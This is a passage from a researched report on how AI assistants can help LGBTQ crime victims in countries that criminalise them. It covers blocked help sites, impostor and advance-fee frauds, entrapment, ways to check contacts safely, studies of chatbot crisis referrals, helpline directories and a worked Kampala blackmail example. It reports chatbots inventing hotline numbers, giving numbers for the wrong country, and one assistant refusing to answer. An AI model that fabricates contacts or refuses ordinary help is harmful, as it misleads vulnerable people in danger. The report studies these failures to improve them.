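Much of the help had stopped before the courts acted. In the six months to February 2026, the Network and two similar organisations suspended or ended their direct and emergency support, and kept financial aid mainly for political activists and people facing criminal charges. Centre T, which works with transgender people, gradually closed its Moscow shelter, medical commission and regional chats. Since the ruling it has operated from abroad without volunteers in Russia, so it can advise a victim but cannot send anyone to the hospital with them.

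### Blocked websites

On 30 October 2025, Rainbow Railroad learned that Russia had blocked its website, which many applicants need to reach the help form. In 2023 it received 464 requests from Russia and arranged 15 emergency relocations. In 2025 it received more than 600 requests from Russian citizens or people living in Russia, over 50% more than the year before. Russians still in the country made 65% of these requests. The site was available for ten months of 2025, so these figures do not show how many people the block has kept away.

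Russia has also blocked the sites of LGBTQ centres in Mongolia, Tel Aviv and Durham in the United States, according to Urania Institute's *Russia Blocks Foreign Websites of LGBT Centers and Media*. A group whose page won't load may therefore still be working. Getting around a block can be legally risky, because Russia has widened its laws against viewing "extremist" material. A friend abroad can look at the page instead.

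### Why Russia matters to criminalising countries

An assistant would miss all of this if it only checked whether a country bans same-sex acts. Some criminalising countries, including Niger, also punish support for LGBTQ people, and Senegal has banned the promotion of homosexuality, as *West Africa Sees Surge in Anti-LGBTQ+ Legislation* (2026) notes. If police in these countries seize a group's phones or files, its clients are in more danger than in Russia, because a message asking for help may describe a relationship that is a crime.

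Russia has issued at least 11 bans. That minimum is fairly reliable, but secret rulings could add more. In October, Mediazona reported that at least 32 people in 14 regions were facing criminal charges for "LGBT extremism", citing a July report by OVD-Info. No similar count exists for fraud or infiltration.

### Impostors and advance fees

Many swindlers use the name of a real organisation. UNHCR's *Online fraud schemes* warns of fake apps and websites, calls from people posing as its staff, and messages that promise resettlement or faster registration for a fee. Others claim to know someone who works for the agency, according to UNHCR's *Resettlement & Fraud*. In a WhatsApp message to refugees, UNHCR warned that people who respond to such offers risk being kidnapped for ransom. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation that swindlers also impersonate, says they typically create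 a false sense of urgency.

UNHCR asks victims of fraud to report it to the agency or the local authorities. In a country that criminalises same-sex relations, an LGBTQ refugee may only be able to report safely to UNHCR. The agency cannot investigate fraudsters who have no connection with it, its partners or displaced people, but a report can still help it warn others.

In a more elaborate fraud, swindlers invited activists to LGBTQ conferences in Canada that did not exist, and offered scholarships to those who paid large application fees and sent personal data, according to Erasing 76 Crimes' *Scamsters prey on LGBTQ+ activists from the Global South*. They used the name of a real Canadian charity that had no website and did not focus on LGBTQ people, and edited its logo into a photograph of a real event. The offer was attractive because a conference can provide a legitimate visa and a chance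 to claim asylum, as Xtra's *This online scam is putting the LGBTQ2S+ global activist community at risk* explains. Anyone who replied also gave a stranger their name and revealed that they campaigned for LGBTQ rights in a country such as Ghana.

A caller claiming to head Cameroon's state mining company tried something similar with Alternatives Cameroun, an LGBTQ health group. According to Erasing 76 Crimes, he said the government had selected the group for a conference with a registration fee of 300,000 CFA francs. Participants would also have had to take a Covid-19 test at the police academy.

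### The trade in false asylum claims

Some Ugandans who are not LGBTQ pay for help to claim asylum as LGBTQ people. Dutch immigration officials began to suspect this in 2018, and later said they had uncovered networks that coached applicants in invented life stories. According to Segawa's June 2024 article, *LGBT Ugandans Shut Out From Asylum by Impostors*, others sold ready-made visa applications for about 2,500 euros. One heterosexual woman told Segawa that she had cut her hair short and worn men's clothes to pass as a lesbian, but almost five years later the Dutch authorities still did not believe her.

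This may be harming real applicants. According to a Dutch LGBTQ rights group, the share of Ugandan asylum claims that the Netherlands accepted fell from about 50% in 2015 to 29% in 2018. The cause could be more false claims or officials becoming too suspicious. The group studied ten Ugandan files and found that only one applicant had received asylum, but ten cases are too few to settle the question. The immigration department denies that it treats Ugandans differently.

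Segawa also describes two LGBTQ Ugandans who said they were asked for money. Genesis said a lawyer had asked him for $3,000 to help with his asylum application, which he could not afford. This may have been a scam or a high but legitimate fee, since private lawyers are allowed to charge. Ariana Mutomi, a transgender woman who went to Kenya's Kakuma camp at 16, said an official working with UNHCR had asked her for $4,000 to speed up her case. UNHCR's services are free, so if her account is accurate, the official was corrupt. She returned to Uganda the following month. A UNHCR spokesperson said the agency assesses every such report and can dismiss staff.

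Similar businesses operate in countries where refugees claim asylum. In April 2026 the BBC sent reporters posing as foreign students to immigration advisers in Britain. One adviser quoted £7,000 for a false claim to be gay, according to Geo News' *Law firms helping migrants pose as gay to get asylum in UK*. In October, British officials arrested three people in a separate investigation into fake letters and staged photographs, which allegedly cost between £1,000 and £4,500. Officials are reviewing more than 100 asylum claims linked to a Bangladeshi LGBTQ community group in London, according to Instinct Magazine's *Asylum Probe*.

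These are allegations, and the 100 claims are suspected fakes, not cases of LGBTQ people losing money. But real applicants with a letter from a group like this should be worried, because immigration judges had already called some of the group's evidence unreliable. Some of the advisers in the BBC investigation worked for law firms, so checking that an adviser has an office and a professional title is not enough. LGBTQ people should avoid anyone who offers to improve a true story.

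### Infiltration is rarely proved

Published reports contain very little proof that police or criminals have planted someone inside an LGBTQ group, chat or shelter. This does not show that infiltration is rare, because successful informers stay hidden and a group that discovers one may keep quiet to avoid frightening its clients. In Russia, closed hearings would also conceal an informer's evidence.

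When police raid a meeting, there are usually possible explanations other than a spy in the group. A neighbour may have complained, or the police may have read the invitation on somebody's phone. In Volgograd, a court sentenced a man to seven years in prison for running an LGBTQ page that had a closed chat and a donation link, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Администратор ЛГБТ*-сообщества в Волгограде получил 7 лет колонии*. The page also carried pornography that two members had made. Investigators could have learned about the chat from an informer, from a member's phone or from the page itself.

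People can join a group under false pretences. Mutomi said that other Ugandans in Kakuma had told her they were only pretending to be LGBTQ. Monalisa Ankintole of Transgender Equality Uganda told Segawa that such people take advantage of a welcoming community. The pretenders wanted asylum, but a police informer could get in the same way.

So groups have good reason to question newcomers, and victims should not take this as hostility. Victims can protect themselves by asking to deal with one staff member instead of joining a group chat. A single member who is careless with their phone could expose anything victims post in the chat, including a photograph or the name of their street.

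### Entrapment is much better documented

Entrapment usually involves a fake date rather than a fake organisation. TIERs recorded 84 entrapment cases in Nigeria, about 15% of all the cases it verified. In an earlier Nigerian case, police first thought a blackmail ring had taken $3,260 from eight men, then concluded there were probably many more victims. They caught the gang using officers who pretended to be gay. But they could not promise that victims who came forward would escape prosecution, Metro Weekly reported.

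Many victims tell someone other than the police. In *Emotional Blackmail of Gender and Sexually Diverse Persons*, a man describes going to a date's house, where several men forced him to undress, filmed him and demanded the equivalent of $25. His brother sent the money without learning what it was for. The man worked for a community organisation and told his boss, who comforted him. He did not go to the police because he expected them to arrest him.

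Attackers can also lure victims by offering help. In 2021 a gay man in Kabul spent three weeks talking on social media to someone who promised him a safe way out of Afghanistan. When they met, two Taliban members raped and beat him, then demanded his father's number so they could out him, according to Evans (2021), in *Afghanistan*. They had not infiltrated a group or, as far as the report shows, pretended to represent one. An Afghan activist expected more attacks of this kind, but one case is little evidence of how often they happen.

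### How to check a contact without exposing the victim

An assistant with web access can do much of the checking, so the victim does not have to search for several LGBTQ groups on a phone that relatives or police might inspect. The checks should not delay a trip to hospital or an escape from an attacker.

A check can begin by looking for a recent sign of activity, such as a dated post, a news interview or a new report. This removes many outdated entries, but a lack of recent activity proves little. T9 NSK deleted its website and social media pages before a court had banned it. A recent post can also mislead, because impostors can post every day and a banned group may stay active, as SK SOS did. Anyone who relied in July on the Network's promise to continue would have been wrong within weeks.

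A known international organisation may be able to confirm that a group is real. ILGA World has members in many countries, and Outright International and Front Line Defenders work with local groups. But they may take days to answer, and they should not reveal a hidden group to a stranger, so a refusal does not show whether the group is real. Even if they confirm that a group exists, they may not know who is answering its phone that week. International organisations also make mistakes. Rainbow Railroad's statement on the Russian block wrongly said that Hungary had criminalised same-sex relations in 2025.

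In Russia, this check could be a crime. The government declared ILGA World "undesirable" in January 2026, and Russians found guilty of engaging with such an organisation face up to six years in prison. A Russian user should not write to ILGA World, but an assistant can still consult what it has published.

A group's phone number or email address should appear in two independent places, such as the group's own page and a funder's. Comparing them can expose an impostor who has copied the group's name and logo but needs victims to ring a different number. The check fails if one source has copied the other or both are out of date. Checking only the name is weaker still. The charity named in the Canadian conference fraud was real, so an activist who looked it up might have felt reassured. The activist needed to find the charity's contact details somewhere other than the invitation and ask whether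 it was holding a conference. Similarly, a victim who receives an unprompted offer of help should stop replying, contact the organisation through details found elsewhere and ask whether that person works there.

The first message can leave out the victim's name and location and say only that someone has been robbed, cannot go to the police and would like to know what help the group offers. But a messaging app may show the sender's phone number and photograph, so the victim should check their own profile before sending it. A local group will need to know the city before it can find the victim somewhere to stay, and may distrust someone who reveals nothing. The victim can add the city after a sensible reply, and the name once the group has explained who will see it.

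This approach does not work with Rainbow Railroad, whose form requires an email address and asks for a full account. The website may also record a visitor's general location and device through Google Analytics. An applicant therefore has to confirm that the site is genuine before filling in anything.

A demand for money is the clearest warning sign, particularly from someone who claims to represent UNHCR. It is less useful for judging lawyers and passport offices, which may charge legitimate fees. A victim can ask a lawyer for a written list of costs and compare it with what a local group says is normal. But some of the most dangerous people don't ask for money. The men in Kabul wanted a meeting, and a police officer may only want a confession.

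If a meeting is necessary, the victim can suggest a busy place in daylight and tell one trusted person where it is, preferably face to face. Attackers who take the victim's phone may see who was told, as happened to Israel, a victim in Nigeria.

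## Tests of AI assistants: do they name help that exists and is safe

No published test seems to cover LGBTQ crime victims in criminalising countries who ask an AI assistant where to get help. In the closest tests, researchers posed as people in a mental health crisis and noted which helplines the chatbots offered. These tests are relevant because a helpline, like a local group, can be closed, abroad or invented, and because some blackmail victims have suicidal thoughts. But the tests generally count a correct emergency number as a success, even though in Kampala that number may connect a gay man to the officers who would arrest him.

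### Wrong countries and dead numbers

In August 2025, a team from Wrocław in Poland published a test of 29 chatbots: 24 mental health apps and five general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The researchers sent each chatbot increasingly alarming messages, the last of which said the user was about to swallow a bottle of pills. They rated 15 chatbots marginal, 14 inadequate and none adequate. According to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026), 23 chatbots suggested emergency care, but 18 of those first gave numbers for a different country. At most five of the 29 therefore gave a usable number at the first attempt.

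Lead author Wojciech Pichowicz said that only slightly more than half of the chatbots gave the correct local number even when the country was named, according to Science in Poland's *Mental health chatbots fail to respond adequately to suicide risk*.

The big general-purpose assistants did somewhat better in a small test for The Verge in December 2025. In *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers*, Hart, who was in London, told several chatbots that he was thinking of hurting himself and wanted a hotline number. ChatGPT and Gemini immediately gave correct British services. Claude, DeepSeek and Character.AI gave him American lines, though some also listed a few international numbers or asked where he was. Meta AI refused to answer, then offered resources for Florida when he asked again without mentioning self-harm. Meta blamed a technical fault and fixed it. Most of the chatbots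 found suitable services once he said he was in the UK.

Hart also used a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from another country, and ChatGPT and Gemini gave numbers for the country he had chosen. An LGBTQ person in Kampala who relies on a VPN for safety could therefore get a list of Dutch services if the VPN runs through Amsterdam. An assistant should ask for the country before suggesting any services, even if it can detect a location. The experts Hart interviewed also wanted chatbots to ask first, because a person in distress may give up after one useless number.

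Other tests found numbers that were out of date or had never existed. In a study by the research organisation RAND, ChatGPT consistently gave an old American hotline number instead of the current one, PsyPost reported. That mistake did little harm because the old number still works, but calls to a Ugandan group that has lost its office are unlikely to be redirected. Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, gave testers invented hotline numbers with too many digits, according to Futurism. Such numbers fail when dialled, but an invented number of the right length may belong to a stranger.

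Chatbots sometimes give no contact at all. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* reports that only three of seven chatbots gave a specific phone number in a crisis, and two of those did so only two messages after the user had mentioned suicide. In *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs*, Shah, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had clinicians assess 180 replies from six models. This study is more relevant to crime victims because its prompts covered domestic violence as well as suicide. Most models gave sympathetic replies, but few consistently offered practical support.

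A larger study, *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025), tested five models on 2,046 messages. Another AI model scored the replies after the researchers had compared its judgements with those of human experts. All five models relied heavily on stock replies and often misread the user's situation. The researchers warn about replies that list closed or invented helplines, and they want answers that fit the user's location.

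### Newer models still leave out the practical step

The models in most of these studies are now old. The most thorough recent test, *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, October 2026), scored 25 leading models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote the users' messages and set the criteria for a good reply to each conversation. The best model met 88% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the middle-ranking model met 71%.

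The models were better at recognising a crisis than at saying what to do about it. In 35% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one of the resources or safety steps the clinicians wanted. The figure was 16% for the top-scoring model and 70% for the weakest. In a sample of 200 of these replies, about 95% offered some route to human help, though often a generic one. In about a fifth of the longer conversations in the sample, the model had named a route earlier but left it out of its final reply.

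These results do not show how the same models would perform in Uganda, because the criteria are based on American crisis services. A high score could even be misleading there, since models earn points for naming the specific service an American clinician would choose and are not penalised for sending someone to a police force that might arrest them. Training a model to do well on such tests might make it more likely to give an emergency number whatever country the user is in.

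Clinicians who assessed chatbots for *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* used a more useful criterion, which was whether the reply dealt with obstacles that might keep someone from using a crisis service. In 11.5% of their ratings of how well chatbots guided users to human care, they saw a high potential for harm because the chatbot had ignored such obstacles. For an LGBTQ victim, the obstacle might be a hostile police officer, a shared phone or a counsellor who thinks homosexuality is a sickness.

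Good and bad advice can also appear in the same answer. An August 2026 evaluation by the research group Transluce used more than 50,000 simulated conversations. It found newer models safer, but some told users to seek support while still supplying harmful material, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). A reply to a blackmail victim could similarly recommend a good legal-aid group in one line and a visit to the nearest police station in the next. This reply would get full marks on a test that only checks whether it names a suitable group.

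### What research on LGBTQ users adds

LGBTQ people may not use chatbots more than others. *I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ, in August and September 2026 about using chatbots for health and relationship advice. Across 15 situations, LGBTQ participants were about 8.5 percentage points less likely than the others to have used one, though with so few people the true difference could be close to zero. Some worried about what happens to their data. Others turned to a chatbot because they had nobody else, or expected it to be less prejudiced than the people around them.

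That last group probably most resembles the isolated victims whom interviews and casework miss, but the survey provides little direct evidence about them. Its participants were paid adult volunteers who answered online in English. More than a third lived in the United States, and the questions did not cover crime.

AI assistants can answer differently when users say they are LGBTQ. In *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?*, Callihoo, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.3 with 50 real questions about problems such as depression and break-ups. They asked each question three times in each of three versions, which said the writer was LGBTQ, said the writer was straight or left the writer's identity out. The answers to LGBTQ writers were about as complete and supportive as the others, but contained more unsupported assumptions and an occasional stereotype.

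If a user asking about loneliness mentions that he is gay, the best answer may well be almost the same as it would be otherwise. But if he has been robbed in Kampala, an unchanged answer would be a serious failure, because his sexuality affects whether it is safe to report the crime. The assistant still should not infer from his sexuality that his family is hostile, that he wants to leave the country or that the robber knew he was gay.

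A questionnaire for judging advice to LGBTQ people comes closer to the test needed here. Among other things, it covers whether a reply gives accurate local resources and considers the risks of the social and cultural setting of the person asking. The questionnaire appears in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025), which proposes a way to decide whether an AI model can replace human judges. The method needs only 50 to 100 examples and at least three people to judge them.

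The missing test could therefore be fairly cheap. Three or more Ugandan paralegals could judge 100 AI replies to invented victims, checking whether each contact exists, whether it would take the case and whether approaching it is dangerous. Researchers could then see whether an AI judge agrees with the paralegals closely enough to score thousands more. The paralegals would have to repeat some of the work every few months, because answers go out of date when groups close. Publishing the full answer key would be unwise, because it would give the police a list of groups that work quietly.

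### Live search and helpline directories

Live search is one of the main ways developers can stop an assistant from relying on its training data. The assistant looks up current web pages and bases its answer on them. This is the only practical way for it to find that Niger's law changed in June or that a Russian court banned a group last week. But a search can return the page of an impostor or a group that has shut down, so the assistant still has to check each contact before naming it.

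The other remedy is a maintained directory. OpenAI uses ThroughLine, a New Zealand company that keeps a list of helplines around the world and runs the public website Find A Helpline. Anthropic, which makes Claude, began using ThroughLine in late 2025. When the software detects a possible crisis, it can show the directory's numbers for the user's country beside the chatbot's reply. Because these numbers come from the directory, the model cannot fabricate them. This should prevent many of the errors in the 2025 tests, if the software has the right country and someone keeps the list up to date.

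A suicide helpline listed in a directory may still be unsafe for an LGBTQ crime victim. ThroughLine's public descriptions of its directory focus on whether services are genuine and available. It does not appear to promise to check whether a helpline involves the police, or how its staff treat gay callers in a country where gay sex is a crime. Some crisis lines send police or an ambulance without the caller's consent if they think the caller is about to die. Several countries also punish attempted suicide, so a caller there could reveal two offences.

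A directory could ask each helpline who runs it, when it contacts the police, whether it records callers' numbers and whether its counsellors have worked with LGBTQ people. It should probably not publish all the answers, because a label such as "safe for gay callers" might help a frightened teenager in Lagos but might also alert the authorities to the helpline. The directory could instead keep such information private and leave out services it considers dangerous.

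Until someone does this work, an assistant can tell a suicidal man that he can describe how he feels to a helpline without mentioning his sexuality or giving his name. He can also start the call by asking in what situations the helpline contacts the police.

### Should an assistant always name emergency services?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's published rules on emergencies leave some room for judgement, because neither requires an assistant to send every crime victim to the police. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets minimum protections that businesses using the model cannot switch off. One is that Claude should point users to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, its models should give clear safety advice and encourage suitable help, including emergency or crisis services, when someone may be in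 imminent physical danger. A threat to publish photographs does not in itself put a life at immediate risk, though it can if the victim is suicidal or his brothers have threatened to kill him.

There is a good case for a simple rule of directing people in danger to emergency services. An assistant cannot see how badly someone is bleeding or hear who is at the door. If it judges from a few messages whether the local police are safe, it will sometimes be wrong, and the mistake could be fatal. Emergency services also include ambulances and fire engines, which an injured person may need wherever they live. When a mob is breaking in, the police may be the only people who can stop it.

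The main argument against the rule is that a stock referral can replace help. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) had 43 therapists and trainees play troubled clients in conversations with one open model, OLMo-2-32b. As the clients disclosed more signs of risk, the model became less likely to invite them to keep talking, which goes against good clinical practice. Other models may behave differently.

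Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 53 people in the United States about chatbots that decline to discuss mental health problems, and then interviewed 16 of them. Mental health professionals rated such refusals slightly more helpful than users did. The participants wanted referrals that fitted the person's circumstances. In a criminalising country, a stock referral can also destroy trust. A man who explains that the police might arrest him, and then reads that he should call them, may reasonably conclude that the assistant has not understood him and stop asking.

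The best compromise is for the assistant to name emergency services whenever someone may die or be seriously injured, and to mention the danger of contacting them at the same time. It should also suggest a hospital or a neighbour's house if the user can reach one safely. When nobody is in immediate danger, the assistant should suggest a lawyer before the police and explain why.

### The conversation is also a record

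A chat with an assistant can expose a victim even if every contact the assistant names is safe. Police who seize an unlocked phone may find the victim's full account of the crime, including how he met the attacker and what they did together. That account would be explicit, unlike messages on a dating app, which are often ambiguous. Many apps also title each conversation automatically, so a relative scrolling through the list might see "Gay blackmail advice" without opening the chat. If the victim is also logged in on a family laptop, the conversation may appear there.

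The warning is only useful if it comes early. Before asking for details, an assistant can ask whether anyone else uses the phone or account, and say that it does not need names, addresses or photographs. It can also suggest a temporary chat if the app has one. These chats normally stay out of the visible history, but the company may keep a copy. OpenAI, for example, has said it may keep them for up to 30 days. Screenshots, notifications and browser history can also remain.

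Deleting an ordinary chat usually removes it from the list, which hides it from a curious brother. Deletion is less certain to protect against a court order or a forensic examination. As with the blackmailer's messages, someone who expects to be arrested should ask a lawyer before deleting anything.

Police could also ask the company for the chat records, but for most victims a phone search is the greater danger, because an officer at a roadside in Kampala needs only the passcode to read the chats.

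### A blackmailed man in Kampala

Suppose a 24-year-old Ugandan in Kampala tells an assistant that a man he met online is threatening to send intimate photos of him to his family unless he pays by tomorrow night. The assistant might reply in one of three ways.

The first reply is to call the police. This is sound advice in much of the world, since blackmail is a crime and police can sometimes trace the payment. But in Uganda the police might arrest the victim instead of the blackmailer, and he would have to show them the photographs to prove the threat. Calling them would be right if the blackmailer were at his door with a knife, but the victim has until tomorrow night and can get legal advice first.

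The second reply lists five Ugandan LGBTQ groups, with phone numbers, which the model produced from its training data. This reply looks much more helpful than the first but may be more dangerous. A model is likely to name Sexual Minorities Uganda, for years the country's best-known LGBTQ organisation, but the government ordered it to stop work in 2022. Other groups may have lost their funding since the model was trained. The model might also give the wrong number for a real group. A frightened man could easily send all five the same message that evening, including his name and the whole story.

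The third reply puts the steps in order of urgency.

1. **In the next few minutes**, the assistant asks whether anyone is on the way to hurt him, whether he is thinking of killing himself and whether anyone else can read his phone. A yes to either of the first two questions changes the whole answer, because he then needs a safe place, a doctor or someone to stay with him before he deals with the photographs.
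2. **Tonight**, he saves the threats, the profile and any payment details. He does not meet the man or send more pictures. He also thinks about who would do him most harm if they saw the photographs, and where he could sleep if his family threw him out.
3. **Before the deadline**, he contacts a lawyer or paralegal about whether to reply, stall or pay. In Uganda the obvious choice is the legal-aid group HRAPF. The assistant checks its current contact details and helps him write a first message that leaves out his name.
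4. **Over the next few days**, he changes his passwords and, if the pictures qualify, uses StopNCII. He can ask about relocation too, but should not count on leaving Uganda.

The assistant should deal with the first step, wait for the man's answer and then go on, rather than send all of this at once. One of Hart's experts recommended a small number of options with direct links, and a man who is panicking may not read past the first paragraph. Rein and colleagues found that longer replies tended to score higher on their test, so a developer who follows such scores too closely could produce an assistant that hides the urgent question among eight others. The last message should repeat the one contact the man needs, since models sometimes drop a referral they gave earlier.

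No published study has tested these three replies against each other with real victims. The argument for the third is based on what lawyers and victims have reported about the police, blackmail and closed groups.

### The same man as a refugee, a British citizen or a 17-year-old

If he were a Ugandan refugee in Nairobi, the assistant would first need to know whether he had registered and what documents he carried. Without documents, he would be at risk in a Kenyan police station whatever he said about the photographs. A local legal-aid group could advise him about the blackmailer, and he should tell UNHCR if the threat made his home unsafe.

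A British citizen visiting Kampala has the much better option of leaving, although this will not stop the blackmailer from sending the photographs to his mother. If he has his passport and can afford a ticket, he may be out of reach of the Ugandan police before any local group replies. If the blackmailer has taken his passport, the British High Commission can issue an emergency travel document, but it may refuse to help him if he is also a Ugandan citizen.

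The answer would change if he were 17. The photographs could legally count as child abuse images, even if he took them himself, so he should save the threats and the profile but not forward the pictures to anyone, including the assistant. He would use Take It Down instead of StopNCII, and he could not relocate through Rainbow Railroad. He should also ask any lawyer, doctor or teacher about their duty to report before giving his name.

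The usual advice to tell a parent could leave a gay teenager homeless. An assistant can ask whether there is an adult he trusts, such as an aunt or a teacher, without assuming that this is a parent. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT that can notify a parent with a linked account if the company sees signs that a teenager may harm himself. Such an alert could save the life of a boy with supportive parents, but a boy whose father would beat him for being gay needs to know about the alerts before he writes that he wants to die.

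General-purpose models gave no suitable referral in about a quarter of simulated conversations with teenagers in trouble, some about sexual assault, according to Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*. Rein and colleagues included conversations with under-18s in their newer test but did not check whether the help was suitable for a minor.

### When is it worth contacting a group?

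A small risk of exposure can matter more than a good chance of help, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose getting useful help before the deadline is worth one unit to the man in Kampala. There is a 60% chance that a group from the model's memory still operates, and a 50% chance that an operating group answers in time. The expected benefit of contacting it is 0.6 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.30 units.

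Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the message exposes him, perhaps because the number belongs to an impostor. He could lose his home, his job and his freedom, so we count exposure as a loss of 50 units. The expected loss from exposure is 0.01 × 50, or 0.50 units. On these numbers he should not send the message, because he would lose 0.20 units on average. If a check cuts the chance of exposure to 0.1%, the expected loss from exposure falls to 0.05 units and contacting the group becomes worthwhile, with an average gain of 0.25 units.

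Contacting three groups instead of one makes the check even more important. The figures below assume that each group's chances are independent of the others'.

| Invented example | One group | Three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Expected cost of exposure without a check | 0.50 | 1.49 |
| Net result without a check | −0.20 | −0.83 |
| Expected cost of exposure with a check | 0.05 | 0.15 |
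| Net result with a check | +0.25 | +0.51 |

In this example, a short list of checked contacts is therefore the best choice and a long list from memory is the worst. The advantage of listing three groups would be smaller in practice because local groups often share a donor.

The check also takes time. If the delay cut the chance of a timely answer from 50% to 40%, the expected benefit of contacting one group would fall to 0.24 units. The net result would still be positive, at 0.19. But if someone were already breaking down his door, even a ten-minute check could do him more harm than good.

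The answer depends heavily on setting the harm from exposure at 50 units, which only the victim can judge. If his family already knows that he is gay and he has somewhere else to live, the harm might be ten units instead. The unchecked message would then have an expected harm of 0.10 units and be worth sending. At 50 units, contacting one group is worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below 0.6%, and nobody has data good enough to tell a risk of 0.6% from one of 0.1%.
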